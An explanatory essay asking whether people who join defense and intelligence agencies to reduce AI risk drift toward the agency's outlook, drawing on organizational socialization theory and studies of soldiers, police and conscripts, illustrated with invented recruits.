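# Do people who join defense and intelligence agencies to reduce AI risk come to think like the agency?

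## What is the worry, and what would count as value drift?

Some people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe take jobs in defense and intelligence agencies, hoping to make government AI programs safer or slower. The worry is that their values will shift toward the agency's before they can change how it works. People in AI safety call this value drift. No study has measured it in people who joined government over AI risk, so most of the evidence comes from other groups, such as soldiers, police officers, officials and earlier generations of reformers.

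Ruth, an invented recruit, has spent four years at a nonprofit testing language models for signs of deception. She joins an intelligence agency because she expects the state to run its own powerful AI systems and wants to slow that work down or at least see it done securely. She is a safety-motivated recruit, meaning someone who takes a government security job mainly to reduce catastrophic risk from AI.

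On her first day, Ruth ranks an AI system that its makers cannot control as the greatest danger, whichever country built it. She ranks theft of a model by a foreign government fourth. Five years later she ranks theft first and sees loss of control as a lesser problem for engineers to solve. Her threat perception, meaning her beliefs about who or what is dangerous, how dangerous and how soon, has changed.

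Ruth has also changed what she will say to outsiders. When she joined, she planned to warn former colleagues, within the law, if the agency's tests found something alarming. She now holds a clearance, which lets her see classified information and binds her to secrecy for life, and she has stopped discussing even matters the secrecy rules don't cover. She has come to think that people who publish worrying test results are careless. When she hears of a new model, she asks how soon China will have one, whereas she used to ask whether anyone could control it. Her new question shows adversary focus, the habit of judging a technology mainly by what a rival state could do with it or gain from it.

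Her old friends think the agency has captured her. Ruth thinks she knows things that they don't. Both could be right.

### Why people take these jobs

The plainest reason to join is access, because someone who wants to hold back a dangerous model can work where officials make that decision. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking and eavesdropping service, now examines commercial AI models. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an industry audience that "we want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the agency scrutinizes unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

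*AI policy in the US government*, a guide from the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, also argues that chances to change policy open and close quickly, and that people already inside government can act on them. It says that carrying out a policy well is often harder than thinking of it, and that even fairly junior staff can matter because decision makers defer to experts.

Experts are also scarce in government. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, found in *Building AI Surge Capacity* that most of the expertise needed to handle an AI-related security crisis is outside government. Existing government teams are small and overextended, including the Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI). Frontier AI companies employ hundreds of safety and security researchers, so one more may make less difference there.

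A government might also build very powerful AI itself. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast some form of government project by 2027 or 2028 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across all cognitive work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) set out seven features that would reduce the risks of a US government program. Someone inside would have to argue for those features. It is unclear whether such a project would be good news. *Whether governments will control AGI is important*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that state control could sharply limit the spread of dangerous systems, but could also concentrate power and make the race between countries more hostile. Intelligence officials have meanwhile moved closer to the centre of AI policy. In October 2026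 President Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new AI task force, as Fortune reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

The case for joining an agency to reduce AI risk depends on the recruit wanting something the agency's other hires do not. An agency can find capable engineers who share its outlook without help from the AI safety field. If the recruit comes to share that outlook, the agency has her skills, the field has lost a researcher, and her friends may worry less than they should because they believe someone who shares their concerns is keeping watch. 80,000 Hours lists this kind of false reassurance among the ways to do harm in government. It also warns that most colleagues in government will not prioritise AI safety, and says it has recommended few Defense Department roles.

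There is some reason to think that people's commitments depend on the company they keep. Marisa Jurczyk interviewed eighteen members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts AI risk among its main causes. Fifteen said they would leave the movement if they lost their connection with its community. Working in a secure building among people with other concerns would loosen that connection for most recruits. But these were committed members guessing about their own futures, and the study was not about government work.

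### Behavior, belief, priorities and values

Ruth's friends can see only her behavior, which is the weakest evidence of what has happened to her. If she stops writing memos against hasty deployment, she may have changed her mind, or she may have noticed that nobody reads them. People who write about drift in altruists use the term "lifestyle drift" for cases where conduct changes but values do not.

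Whether someone counts as having drifted also depends on which behavior is measured. An informal tally from 2018, *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift*, followed 38 donors who gave at roughly a 10% or a 50% level. After five years, 21 of them no longer did. The tally ignored changes of cause, so a donor who moved money from AI research to malaria nets would not count as having drifted. Neither would Ruth, since she still works full time on what she regards as AI risk.

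A person's beliefs change when she takes a new view of the facts, such as how likely a foreign service is to steal a model. Her priorities change when she ranks the aims she already had differently. Ruth, for example, always cared about both human survival and her country's security, but would now give up more of the first for the second. A change in values goes further, because the person gains or loses an aim. If Ruth comes to want American dominance for its own sake, and didn't when she joined, her values have changed. Jurczyk likewise distinguishes "hierarchical" drift, where values change rank, from "transformative" drift, where a person gains or loses a value.

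Often, conduct alone isn't enough to tell whether a person's beliefs or priorities have changed. Suppose people choose what to work on by multiplying the chance of each disaster by how much it would matter to them. Ruth once put the chance of a major theft at 5%, and after reading the agency's reports she puts it at 30%. A colleague still says 5% but now cares six times as much about the loss. The product has risen sixfold for both, so both apply for the same transfer to the counterintelligence team, and their personnel files would look identical.

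A recruit can also stop being useful without changing her mind. Ruth may fear loss of control as much as ever but have stopped objecting because objecting got her invited to fewer meetings. A recruit is absorbed when she no longer restrains the institution, either because her convictions have changed or because she goes along with it despite them. Both can have much the same effect on the outside world.

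### Drift and learning

The forum entry *Value drift* applies the term to any change in the values of a person or a community, and notes that some such changes are desirable. That definition is too broad for judging Ruth. Here value drift means a lasting change in what a person aims at or gives weight to, which they would not have endorsed when they joined and which new evidence does not explain. Learning is a change of view that they would have accepted when they joined if shown the same evidence. If a recruit comes to see a threat as greater without evidence for it, that counts as drift, because it alters what they give weight to, as a new value would.

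Some people doubt that much worry remains once learning is set aside. In the discussion of the forum post *Against value drift*, one participant suspected that people who fear drift are really afraid of finding out that they were wrong. Another replied that, living in the San Francisco Bay Area, they had seen extreme differences of wealth so often that they no longer felt the old flare of frustration. Repetition had changed their reaction without any new argument or fact. A recruit who handles plans for cyberattacks every week may stop being troubled by them in the same way.

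But agencies do know things that outsiders don't. VandeHei reports that in the summer of 2026, at least three AI companies told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and the episode stayed secret for months. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work.

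Suppose Ruth was working at the agency that summer. She grew more worried about Chinese theft but could not say why, and her friends saw a textbook case of adversary focus. In December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and her friends could finally see what might have changed her mind. On that point she had learned something, but the news shows only that a theft would do more damage than she had supposed. It does not show that China is more likely to succeed at one, and it gives her no reason to think uncontrolled AI is less dangerous. If she also began to rank loss of control lower among her worries in those months, the encryption news does not explain why.

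### Three tests

The entry test is whether the person would have accepted the change when they joined, if shown the same evidence. If Ruth had seen her year-five files on her first morning, she would probably have accepted the greater worry about theft. It is harder to think of a document that would have persuaded her to despise people who publish test results.

In practice, the later Ruth is the one answering, and she has an interest in the result. Jurczyk points out that people think well of their own values almost by definition, so it is hard for them to notice a change for the worse in themselves. Half of those eighteen interviewees thought they were generally unlikely to drift. Only two put their own risk near the 40–50% over five years estimated from informal counts.

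It is also philosophically unclear why the Ruth of day one should be the judge. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit great estates. Afraid that his ideals will fade, he signs a document giving the land to the peasants, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to. In middle age he asks, and she refuses. Parfit approves because she made the promise to an earlier self, and the older man cannot release her from it. *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck 1989) argues that this reasoning undermines itself. If the two selves are so distinct that the older cannot release the wife, then the younger had no right to sign away what the older would inherit. If enough of the young man survives in the older one, then the older man keeps some right to release her. Beck's objection seems sound, and it limits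 what the entry test can do. The test can show that Ruth changed without evidence, but not that she was right to begin with, and a recruit may well arrive with a foolish opinion and lose it for no good reason.

The excess test is whether the change goes beyond what the evidence supports, in the direction that suits the agency. Suppose Ruth gives a 20% chance that a rival's AI program is within a year of her own country's, and that an unread file will either raise her estimate to 60% or lower it to 10%. Her estimate before reading should equal the average of the estimates she might hold afterward, weighted by how likely each one is. If the 20% was reasonable, she must therefore expect the alarming result only one time in five, because 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%. Over five years and many unrelated questions, if she reads honestly, she should find many small reassurances and a few large shocks.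 If nearly every revision raises her estimate of the threat that the agency exists to counter, something other than evidence is probably influencing her.

If someone's beliefs have all shifted in one direction, that is a reason to suspect drift, but it doesn't prove it. One big fact can push many beliefs the same way at once, and can do so for everyone at the agency who learns it, as the encryption news might have done. Someone still has to look at the evidence and judge how much change it justified.

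The exit test is whether the change fades after the person leaves. A change based on evidence should last, because leaving doesn't alter the evidence. If Ruth goes back to the nonprofit and within a year ranks loss of control first again, with no new information, then her colleagues and incentives at the agency were sustaining the other view. One participant in the *Against value drift* discussion would say that only her conditions changed, not her values. That is strictly correct, because value drift has to last, but she had still been absorbed into the agency's way of thinking for five years.

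A view that persists after someone leaves the agency is weaker evidence, because both learning and thorough drift persist. Many people who leave also join contractors or think tanks that still reward the agency's outlook. A sound belief can fade too, once its holder stops seeing the reports that kept it current. The duty of secrecy never lapses, so Ruth may still sound like the agency long after she has stopped agreeing with it.

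Classified evidence weakens all of these tests. Ruth cannot show the file to a friend who remembers her earlier views, so the friend cannot estimate how far it should have changed them, and Ruth still cannot say what was in it after she leaves. AI companies have faced a problem similar to that of Ruth's friends. An executive order of June 2026 required the NSA to measure the hacking ability of AI models by a classified process, and Breaking Defense (2026) quoted Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complaining about a benchmark "you can't see or contest".

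Ruth is not much better placed, even if secrecy leaves her judgement intact. Her agency decides what to collect and circulate, and it collects mostly on adversaries, so she could weigh everything she reads fairly and still end up with a one-sided picture. The entry test would not detect this, because her younger self would have drawn the same conclusion from the same material. Later publication sometimes settles the matter, as it partly did with encryption, but nobody can count on that.

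### When nobody has changed

AI staff at an agency could worry far more about China than AI researchers elsewhere do, even if none of them had changed their minds. A survey that found this difference would not by itself show that the agency had socialized them, that is, taught them its outlook.

Selection is the part of a group's distinctive outlook that its members already had when they applied or were hired. Attrition is the departure of people who do not fit, which makes the group more uniform. Suppose 30 of every 100 AI researchers rank a rival state as the main danger. Those who do are keener to apply, so they make up 50 of every 100 new hires. Over five years, 10 of these 50 leave, as do 30 of the 50 who worry more about other things. Of the 60 people who remain, 40, or 67%, rank the rival first. The share has risen from 30% among researchers to 67% among the remaining hires, although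 nobody has changed their mind.

Several features of real hiring could produce selection. FederalGovernmentJobs.us carried an intelligence-community advertisement for a technical director for AI whose remit covers the technology "from both adversary threat and opportunity perspectives". That wording will attract some applicants and put off others. Clearances often require US citizenship, which LawAI notes excludes a significant portion of the AI experts working in America. Past drug use can disqualify people, conflict-of-interest rules burden anyone with shares in an AI company, and the higher clearances can take from six months to over a year. None of these rules is about China, but the people who get through them and are willing to wait that long may not think like the people who gave up.

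80,000 Hours describes government AI policy jobs as prone to burnout and high turnover, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) mentions departures from CAISSI. Departures also distort the evidence about drift. Jurczyk asked interviewees for the names of people who had left effective altruism, but only two of those people agreed to talk, and both were still substantially involved. A researcher who studied safety-motivated recruits through their old friends would likewise find too little drift, because those who had drifted furthest would be the least likely to still be in touch. A survey of current staff would err the other way, by crediting the agency with opinions that its employees already held when they joined. To tell whether people changed their minds or the agency's staff changed, researchers would have to question the same people before they join and again years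 later, including those who quit.

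## How does an organization change the people who join it?

Organizational socialization is the process by which a newcomer learns an organization's tasks, norms and outlook and becomes a full member. Most of it is harmless, and some is necessary. A recruit can't restrain anyone at an agency without knowing which office has to approve a memo or what her colleagues mean by "high confidence". But the people who teach her these things also teach her, often without meaning to, which worries people there consider reasonable.

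Early theorists saw newcomers as material for the organization to shape. According to Thomas's *Organisational Socialisation*, a doctoral thesis on new soldiers and new staff at a professional services firm, this view lasted through the 1970s and gave way from the 1980s onward to one in which newcomers seek out information and partly direct their own adjustment. The later view suits safety-motivated recruits, who arrive with a purpose of their own, but the older research is more useful for understanding what an agency can do to them.

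### Six choices about newcomers

*Toward a theory of organizational socialization* (Van Maanen and Schein, 1977) is the best-known account of how organizations shape newcomers. It describes six pairs of tactics for bringing people in, which an organization may choose deliberately or adopt without planning to. It also predicts which tactics lead newcomers to keep a role as they found it and which lead them to change it. *Socialization practices and their consequences* (Epstein, 1983) explains the reasoning behind each prediction and tests the predictions at a computer firm.

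Suppose two people join the same intelligence agency because they fear that humans will lose control of advanced AI. Colin is 23 and joins a class of graduates training to be analysts. Frances is a 41-year-old AI researcher whose university is lending her to the agency for two years, which the US government calls a detail.

Colin's socialization is collective, because he shares the experience with nineteen classmates, while Frances's is individual. Newcomers in a group tend to settle on the same interpretation of their situation, which leaves little room for unusual ideas, although they can also band together against the organization. The effect on a lone newcomer depends on the people around her. If those people all think alike, Epstein notes, the newcomers they train will come to resemble one another too.

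Formal socialization keeps newcomers apart from working staff while they learn, as in Colin's months in a classroom. Informal socialization puts them straight into the job, which is how Frances starts. Van Maanen and Schein expected formal training to preserve the role, because newcomers learn exactly what they may and may not do. Informal socialization can preserve the role or change it, depending on the newcomer's colleagues.

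A sequential path has known steps. Colin must pass the course, spend a year on each of two desks and then qualify. Frances's path is random, which means nobody knows what a person in her position does next. According to the theory, people who can see the next step should conform in order to reach it, while people who can't should focus on the work.

Newcomers know how long each stage will last under a fixed timetable but not under a variable one. Frances's detail ends on a date written in her contract. Colin's course has an end date too, but his first promotion might take two years or five, and the managers who decide have power over him while he waits. Van Maanen and Schein thought that this kind of uncertainty makes people anxious and that anxious people conform.

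In serial socialization, an experienced member trains a successor. Colin will take over from an analyst who has covered one country's missile forces for a decade, and the easiest way for him to do the job will be to do it as she did. Frances's socialization is disjunctive because her job did not exist last year. She has no predecessor to copy and has to work out for herself what the job is.

The last pair is investiture, which confirms the newcomer's existing identity, and divestiture, which strips some of it away. The agency wanted Frances for what she already knew, and her supervisor asks for her opinion in the first week. Colin's instructors cross out the long, qualified sentences that his professors used to praise, and he learns to write in the agency's style.

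Colin therefore seems likely to leave his role as he found it, while Frances is more likely to change hers. But two of the six predictions for Frances depend on her colleagues. If the agency puts her with a dozen counterintelligence officers, her loosely structured position may do little to protect her views.

A recruit can also change her role without restraining the institution. If Frances found uses for AI that the agency had never thought of, she would be innovative, and her tactics would count as a success under the theory. Edgar Schein's own earlier scheme comes closer to what a safety-motivated recruit needs. As Epstein summarizes it, newcomers may rebel against all of an organization's norms, conform to all of them, or accept only the pivotal ones, which the organization cannot do without. Schein called this last response creative individualism. Secrecy is surely pivotal in an intelligence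 agency. It is harder to say whether a focus on adversaries is pivotal, because the agency exists largely to watch them, and a recruit who rejects that focus entirely may be rejecting the work she was hired to do.

### Confirming an identity or stripping it away

Military boot camp, with its shaved heads and identical clothes, is the standard example of divestiture. For experts the process is less visible. *Organizational Socialization and the Profession of Management* (Schein, 1968) describes an engineering manager who gave each new graduate a circuit that broke several textbook rules and asked for an analysis. The graduate would report that it could not work. The manager then switched it on, said that customers had been buying it for over a year, and told the graduate to find out why it worked. The new engineers came away humbled and eager to learn what else they had missed.

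Classified evidence can lead an AI researcher at an intelligence agency to defer to the agency on questions the evidence doesn't address. Suppose Frances explains why a certain attack on a language model would fail in practice, and her supervisor shows her a classified file revealing that a foreign service has been using it since spring. She has learned something about the attack, but she has also lost some standing, and may begin to defer to her supervisor on unrelated matters, such as whether the agency's own AI system would obey its operators. The file justifies changing her mind about the attack, but any wider deference is a first step toward thinking like the agency.

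Investiture looks kinder than divestiture, and Van Maanen and Schein expected it to leave people free to innovate. Epstein says it gives newcomers a honeymoon period in which the organization makes no unreasonable demands, tolerates their quirks and considers their ideas. Divestiture creates strong ties among colleagues and a good deal of anxiety, both of which encourage conformity.

Gareth Jones complicated this in 1986, when he turned the six pairs into questionnaire scales and sorted the tactics into two groups. Institutionalized tactics are structured and deliberate, while with individualized tactics the organization largely leaves newcomers to themselves. Jones put investiture and fixed timetables in the institutionalized group, alongside tactics that were supposed to preserve the role.

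| Pair of tactics | Expected by Van Maanen and Schein to preserve the role | Institutionalized, according to Jones |
|---|---|---|
| Collective or individual | Collective | Collective |
| Formal or informal | Formal | Formal |
| Sequential or random | Sequential | Sequential |
| Fixed or variable | Variable | Fixed |
| Serial or disjunctive | Serial | Serial |
| Investiture or divestiture | Divestiture | Investiture |

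For a safety-motivated recruit, the disagreement over investiture matters more than the one over timetables. A warm welcome may make her secure enough to object, or so fond of the place that objecting feels ungracious. Research that adds all six scales into one score cannot separate these possibilities, because it automatically counts a welcoming organization as more institutionalized. Researchers also have not agreed on how to group the tactics. *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization* (Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) found studies that treated them as six separate tactics, as three, and as one.

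In a field experiment that bears more directly on the question, Cable, Gino and Staats (2013) worked with a large outsourcing company in India that varied how it introduced new staff to their jobs. Some newcomers had an introduction built around their own strengths and identities, others heard mainly about the pride of belonging to the company, and the rest got the usual skills training. After six months, those whose introduction had focused on their own strengths and identities were more likely to still work there, and their customers were more satisfied. So investiture seems to keep people in their jobs. It may keep a safety-motivated recruit from quitting in disgust, but it may also give every other influence more time to change her. The experiment doesn't show which effect is larger, since call-center staff have little occasion to oppose their employer's purpose.

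An agency can also confirm one part of a person's identity and strip away another. Frances's supervisor may treat her as the office's expert on neural networks, while the security rules stop her from publishing her findings and talking through problems with friends elsewhere, as she used to. Her answers to a questionnaire would probably be scored as investiture, because she feels valued. But the agency values her technical skill, which it could have found in someone who had never worried about AI. If people mostly praise that skill and fall silent when she raises her worry, she will learn to stick to technical matters in meetings.

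### What the studies measured

The evidence that structured induction makes people more conventional is fairly consistent, though most of it comes from ordinary employers. In the 1990s, Ashforth and Saks, in *Socialization tactics*, surveyed business school graduates four months and ten months into new jobs. Those who described a more structured, or "institutionalized", induction reported trying less to change their roles and changing them less. They also reported less stress and more job satisfaction, felt more committed to the organization and identified with it more. A survey of 160 newly hired information-systems staff in five cities also found that those who had a more institutionalized induction tended to leave their roles as they were.

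This is a difficulty for anyone advising recruits, because the kind of start that makes them happy in the job and likely to stay also seems to make them less likely to change anything. But newcomers in these surveys reported both how they were treated and how they felt afterward, so those who were content may have remembered their induction as more orderly than it was. Trying to change a role could also mean something as minor as reorganizing the sales reports.

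Epstein tested the theory by starting with the outcome and looking for the tactics. The engineering department she studied was known for innovation, so if the theory was right, it should have used the tactics that produce innovators. The thirteen supervisors she interviewed described practices that matched six of seven predictions (she had added a seventh pair of tactics, about competition for promotion). The exception was timetables, which were loose but did not produce the anxious conformity that the theory predicted. She suggested that a fast-growing technology company did not need fixed ones.

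The six-out-of-seven result is weaker than it sounds, because Epstein asked supervisors how they brought people in and did not measure what became of the newcomers. She also found that the firm looked for individualistic and creative people, so a department could have been innovative because of whom it hired, not how it brought them in. Similarly, a security agency's workforce may be cautious because cautious people applied.

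*Newcomer adjustment during organizational socialization* (Bauer, Bodner and colleagues, 2007) is a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier results, covering 70 samples of newcomers. It tested whether an organization's tactics and a newcomer's own search for information lead to adjustment, meaning that she understands her role, feels able to do it and is accepted by her colleagues. It also tested whether adjustment then leads to satisfaction, commitment, better performance and a wish to stay. The results broadly supported both links, and institutionalized tactics were associated with better adjustment. The 2025 update drew on 183 studies. It covered more possible causes, such as a newcomer's personality and the support she gets from colleagues, and added two outcomes, well-being and the feeling of fitting in.

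None of these outcomes is a moral or political value. A recruit could score at the top of every scale while wanting exactly what she wanted on her first day, perhaps because the agency had given her real influence over its AI program, or she could score that high because she no longer saw anything to object to. The research shows that employers can make newcomers feel competent and attached within months, but it doesn't show that they can change what newcomers think is worth protecting. Attrition makes even the finding about competence and attachment less certain. The 2025 review cites an estimate that over a third of new hires left within a year, and those still answering questionnaires at ten months are likely to be the ones the job suited.

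Chatman (1991), in *Matching People and Organizations*, came closer to measuring values. She followed 171 new auditors at eight of the largest American accounting firms and compared their values with their firm's when they joined and over their first year. Auditors whose values already matched on arrival settled in faster, which is an effect of selection. But those who went through the most vigorous socialization later fitted the firm's values better than those who did not, and the auditors who fitted best were more satisfied and stayed longer.

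This is the best evidence among these studies that an employer can change a newcomer's values as well as her mood, but it has two limits. First, auditors who already felt drawn to a firm may have taken part more eagerly in its activities, so the intensity of their socialization was partly their own doing. Second, the values were workplace values, such as being careful or working in a team, and a person can come to value attention to detail without giving up any conviction about the future of humanity. Research on soldiers, police and officials, whose employers ask more of them than accounting firms do, is better suited to testing whether the same pressure changes deeper convictions.

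### Four ways a newcomer comes round

The tactics cover what an organization does but not what happens inside the person, which affects how long any change is likely to last.

New people depend on their colleagues for information. Researchers questioned British Army recruits three times during their first eight weeks of training and found that the Army's tactics for inducting them affected their attitudes through what they learned. Tactics that helped recruits find out how the Army worked were associated with better attitudes toward it. The recruits adjusted quickly, within those eight weeks. But they were mostly learning how to get by in the Army, and a recruit can pick up a regiment's customs without seeing any evidence that its view of the world is right.

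Much of this information comes from ordinary co-workers. Thomas describes earlier research in which newcomers rated their peers, senior colleagues and supervisors as more available and more helpful than their employers' planned orientation programs. An agency could therefore run a balanced training course and still pass on a one-sided outlook through everyday conversation. Frances would be especially exposed to this, since she has no classmates and cannot discuss her work with anyone outside. Her former colleagues would once have told her when an argument was weak, but now only people already working on a classified problem can check her reasoning about it.

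*Analytic Culture in the US Intelligence Community* (Johnston, 2005), an anthropologist's observational study published by the CIA's own research center, found that American intelligence analysts had no standard method. They commonly began with a little brainstorming based on what their office had already written, which favored conclusions that agreed with earlier ones. Managers worried more about making errors than about missing surprises, and urgent reporting left less time for deeper research. Colin's first paper on a foreign AI laboratory will therefore probably start from the last paper on it. He has a deadline and no views of his own about the laboratory, and agreeing with the earlier paper is quick and safe. By the time he writes his tenth, the earlier papers will include some of his own.

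Nobody in this story has tried to persuade Colin of anything. Johnston's book recommends more formal socialization programs, which might give newcomers better habits than they pick up in a busy office. According to Van Maanen and Schein, such programs would also make newcomers more alike and more inclined to preserve the job as they found it. The effect would depend on what the programs taught, since a formal course that trained analysts to challenge the office's previous conclusions could still produce analysts who disagree with their colleagues. Johnston's book is also two decades old, and a technical team testing AI models in 2026 may work quite differently from the analysts he observed.

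Newcomers also come to identify with the group. They see themselves as members, so its successes please them and insults to it hurt. Among the business graduates Ashforth and Saks questioned, those whose start had been more institutionalized identified more with their organization. A person who identifies with an agency starts calling it "we" and hears a critical article by an old friend as an attack on people she likes. She may still agree with much of the article, but she will think of the colleague who worked all weekend to fix the problem it describes, and she will want the writer to have known about that. Some of this is fairness, and outsiders should show more of it too. It becomes drift when she asks for stronger evidence from the agency's critics than from the agency.

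A difficult entry process can itself make people value an organization more. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash, such as "I went through a great deal to get this" and "this isn't worth much", and people often relieve it by deciding that the thing was worth it. In a 1959 experiment, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills had some women read embarrassing material aloud before they could join a discussion group. The discussion was dull, but those women rated it more highly than women who had got in easily. A recruit to an intelligence agency may wait a year for a clearance, answer questions about her debts and former partners, and take a large pay cut. Schein described a slower version, in which an organization gets a newcomer to make a series of small commitments that she can justify to herself only by accepting its values. Frances might help with one minor test of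 an offensive tool, then a larger one, and by the third have come up with reasons why such tools are needed.

Dissonance can also strengthen the purpose a person joined with. If Frances tells herself that she put up with the investigation and the pay cut to make government AI safer, those sacrifices can make her more committed to that goal, as long as she believes she is achieving it. If she has changed nothing after two years, she can admit that the sacrifices were wasted or decide that the agency's ordinary mission was always worth serving. Dissonance is therefore more likely to draw someone toward the agency's thinking if she has little to show for her time than if she has won a few arguments.

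The last route is reward. Organizations promote people who fit, and newcomers notice. Epstein's seventh pair of tactics contrasts contests, where everyone keeps competing on equal terms, with tournaments, where a single failure can permanently exclude a person from further competition, which makes it safer to conform. In *Police Socialization*, Van Maanen describes new police officers learning a similar lesson and soon adopting a "lay low, don't make waves" approach to the job.

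Rewards first change how newcomers behave, and may never change anything else. Cable and colleagues point out that newcomers can comply outwardly without accepting an organization's values, and that suppressing one's identity at work is upsetting and tiring. Someone who does this could quit, or could start to believe what she has been saying because that is less tiring.

Whether these changes last after someone leaves may depend on what caused them. Views reinforced by the prospect of promotion should weaken once the agency no longer controls her career, as should views based on limited information once she hears outside arguments again. A belief that justifies a past sacrifice has no such reason to fade, because leaving doesn't undo the sacrifice. Frances is partly protected from the influence of rewards because her university will decide her next promotion and her detail has an end date.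 She would lose most of that protection if she started hoping for a permanent post, even before she signed a contract.

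## Do soldiers, police and officials change, or were they different when they joined?

American service members are, on average, more patriotic, nationalistic, conservative and traditional than civilians. Working for a security institution could give people this outlook, which would be bad news for a recruit like Ruth, or people who already have it may be more likely to join. A survey that compares members with non-members can't separate these two explanations.

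*Officers and civilians* (Garnett, Leuprecht and Caal-Lam, 2025) compared the answers of over 1,000 former students of Canada's military colleges with those from a national election survey. The former students took more interest in politics and felt more able to influence it, but they were no more satisfied with Canadian democracy. Garnett and colleagues point out that candidates must make a special effort to enter such a college, and that the college then socializes them systematically. Either could explain why its former students take more interest in politics than other Canadians.

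### How researchers separate selection from change

Researchers learn more from a panel study, which follows the same people from before they join, and still more if the study also follows people who never join. Suppose new police officers rate how dangerous their city is on a scale from 0 to 100. They average 60 on their first day and 66 two years later. People of the same age who took other jobs average 50 and then 54.

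After two years, the officers score 12 points higher than the others. The gap was already 10 points on the first day, so that part comes from selection. The officers' scores rose by 6 points, but the others' rose by 4, perhaps because crime went up or everyone got older, so police work may have added 2 points. Someone who surveyed both groups only at the end might have attributed all 12 points to police work, and someone who followed only the officers might have attributed 6 points to it.

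This subtraction assumes that the officers' scores would have risen by 4 points, like everyone else's, if they had taken other jobs. That may be wrong, because a person who chooses police work at 22 may already be growing more fearful of the city. Some researchers match each recruit with a civilian who gave similar answers at the start, but they can match people only on what they measured.

A draft lottery deals with this problem. If the army calls men up by chance, those called and those passed over start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. A researcher can then survey both groups decades later without having questioned anyone beforehand. She has to compare all the men whose numbers came up with all the men whose numbers did not, whether or not they served, because some of those called up will have failed the medical examination and some of the others will have volunteered.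 She then divides the difference between the groups by how much the draw raised the chance of serving. If men whose numbers came up were 40 percentage points more likely to serve, and support for some policy is 4 points higher in their group, then service raised support by 10 points (4 ÷ 0.4) among the men who served because of the draw.

None of these methods can show whether people changed their views because they learned something or because they drifted toward the institution's views. Comparing men by draft lottery might show that a year in the army made them more afraid of a neighboring country, but not whether that fear came from anything they had learned about the country.

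### What American enlistees already believed

Monitoring the Future, a research program at the University of Michigan, has surveyed about 16,000 American high school seniors every spring since 1975 and follows some of them for several years after graduation. *Distinctive Military Attitudes among U.S. Enlistees, 1976-1997* (Bachman, Freedman-Doan and colleagues, 2000) used these surveys to compare young men who enlisted with those who took full-time jobs and those who went to college.

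The enlistees wanted more military spending and more military influence over national affairs than the other two groups, but they had wanted both while still at school, and the gap hardly changed afterward. They also favored American military supremacy more than other young men did, and that gap widened after graduation. They were more willing to support military intervention abroad than men who had gone straight into civilian jobs, though no more so than college students, and enlisting did not make them more willing. *Social and Cultural Dynamics of American Military Organization* (Segal, 2004), by one of the study's co-authors, concluded that most of the differences came from self-selection. Where the military did seem to change people, it tended to enlarge a difference already visible at school.

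This is only mildly reassuring about Ruth, because the enlistees moved a little further in a direction they had already chosen, and she would have to move in one she hadn't chosen. The one question on which their views changed, military supremacy, is also the closest of the three to adversary focus.

Selection can begin well before anyone signs up. Of the male seniors who said they would definitely serve, 70% joined within six years. Segal also describes a study of new cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, whose values already resembled those of career-minded military personnel. They agreed closely with one another and gave little support to independence or self-control. Some of them had probably begun adapting to the army before they arrived because they expected to join it. Ruth might do the same if she spent her year of waiting for a clearance reading about Chinese espionage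 and practicing how to sound like an intelligence officer. Researchers who surveyed her on her first day would count that change as selection.

Rules can also change how people behave or who applies. In the same Michigan surveys, illegal drug use fell more among recruits than among their civilian peers, and marijuana and cocaine use in the services dropped after routine testing began. When the services banned smoking during basic training, fewer heavy smokers enlisted. The ban seems to have deterred them, and there was little sign that training made anyone quit smoking.

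### Personality in German and Swiss conscripts

Until 2011 Germany required young men to do military service, or civilian service if they objected on grounds of conscience. Researchers could therefore compare two groups who had interrupted their lives for the same nine months. For *Military Training and Personality Trait Development* (2012), Jackson, Thoemmes and colleagues tested young men in high school and followed them for six years.

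Those who chose the army had been less agreeable (less warm and accommodating) at school, as well as less neurotic and less open to new experiences. The gap in agreeableness was 0.29 standard deviations, and the other two gaps were about half as large. Psychologists usually call a gap of 0.2 standard deviations small and one of 0.5 moderate.

To estimate the effect of service, the researchers matched 241 soldiers with 628 civilians who had similar personalities beforehand. *Be all you can be* (Fradera, 2012) reports that the civilians' agreeableness rose by 0.32 standard deviations between the test at school and a test two years after training, while the soldiers' rose by only 0.21. Both groups also became more conscientious and less neurotic, by similar amounts. The headline of Washington University in St. Louis' *Military service changes personality, makes vets less agreeable* (2012) is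 therefore true only by comparison with civilians, because the soldiers also became more agreeable.

The difference between the two increases, 0.11, is well under half the gap that existed at school. But it lasted, and five years after training, when the men were at university or in ordinary jobs, the former soldiers were still less agreeable than the civilians. Rewards don't easily explain this, since nobody in those jobs was promoting them for acting like soldiers.

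The soldiers' values may not have drifted, since a person can become less accommodating and still want the same things. Becoming less accommodating might even help someone whose purpose is to object. Jackson remarked that less agreeable people are often more willing to make unpopular decisions.

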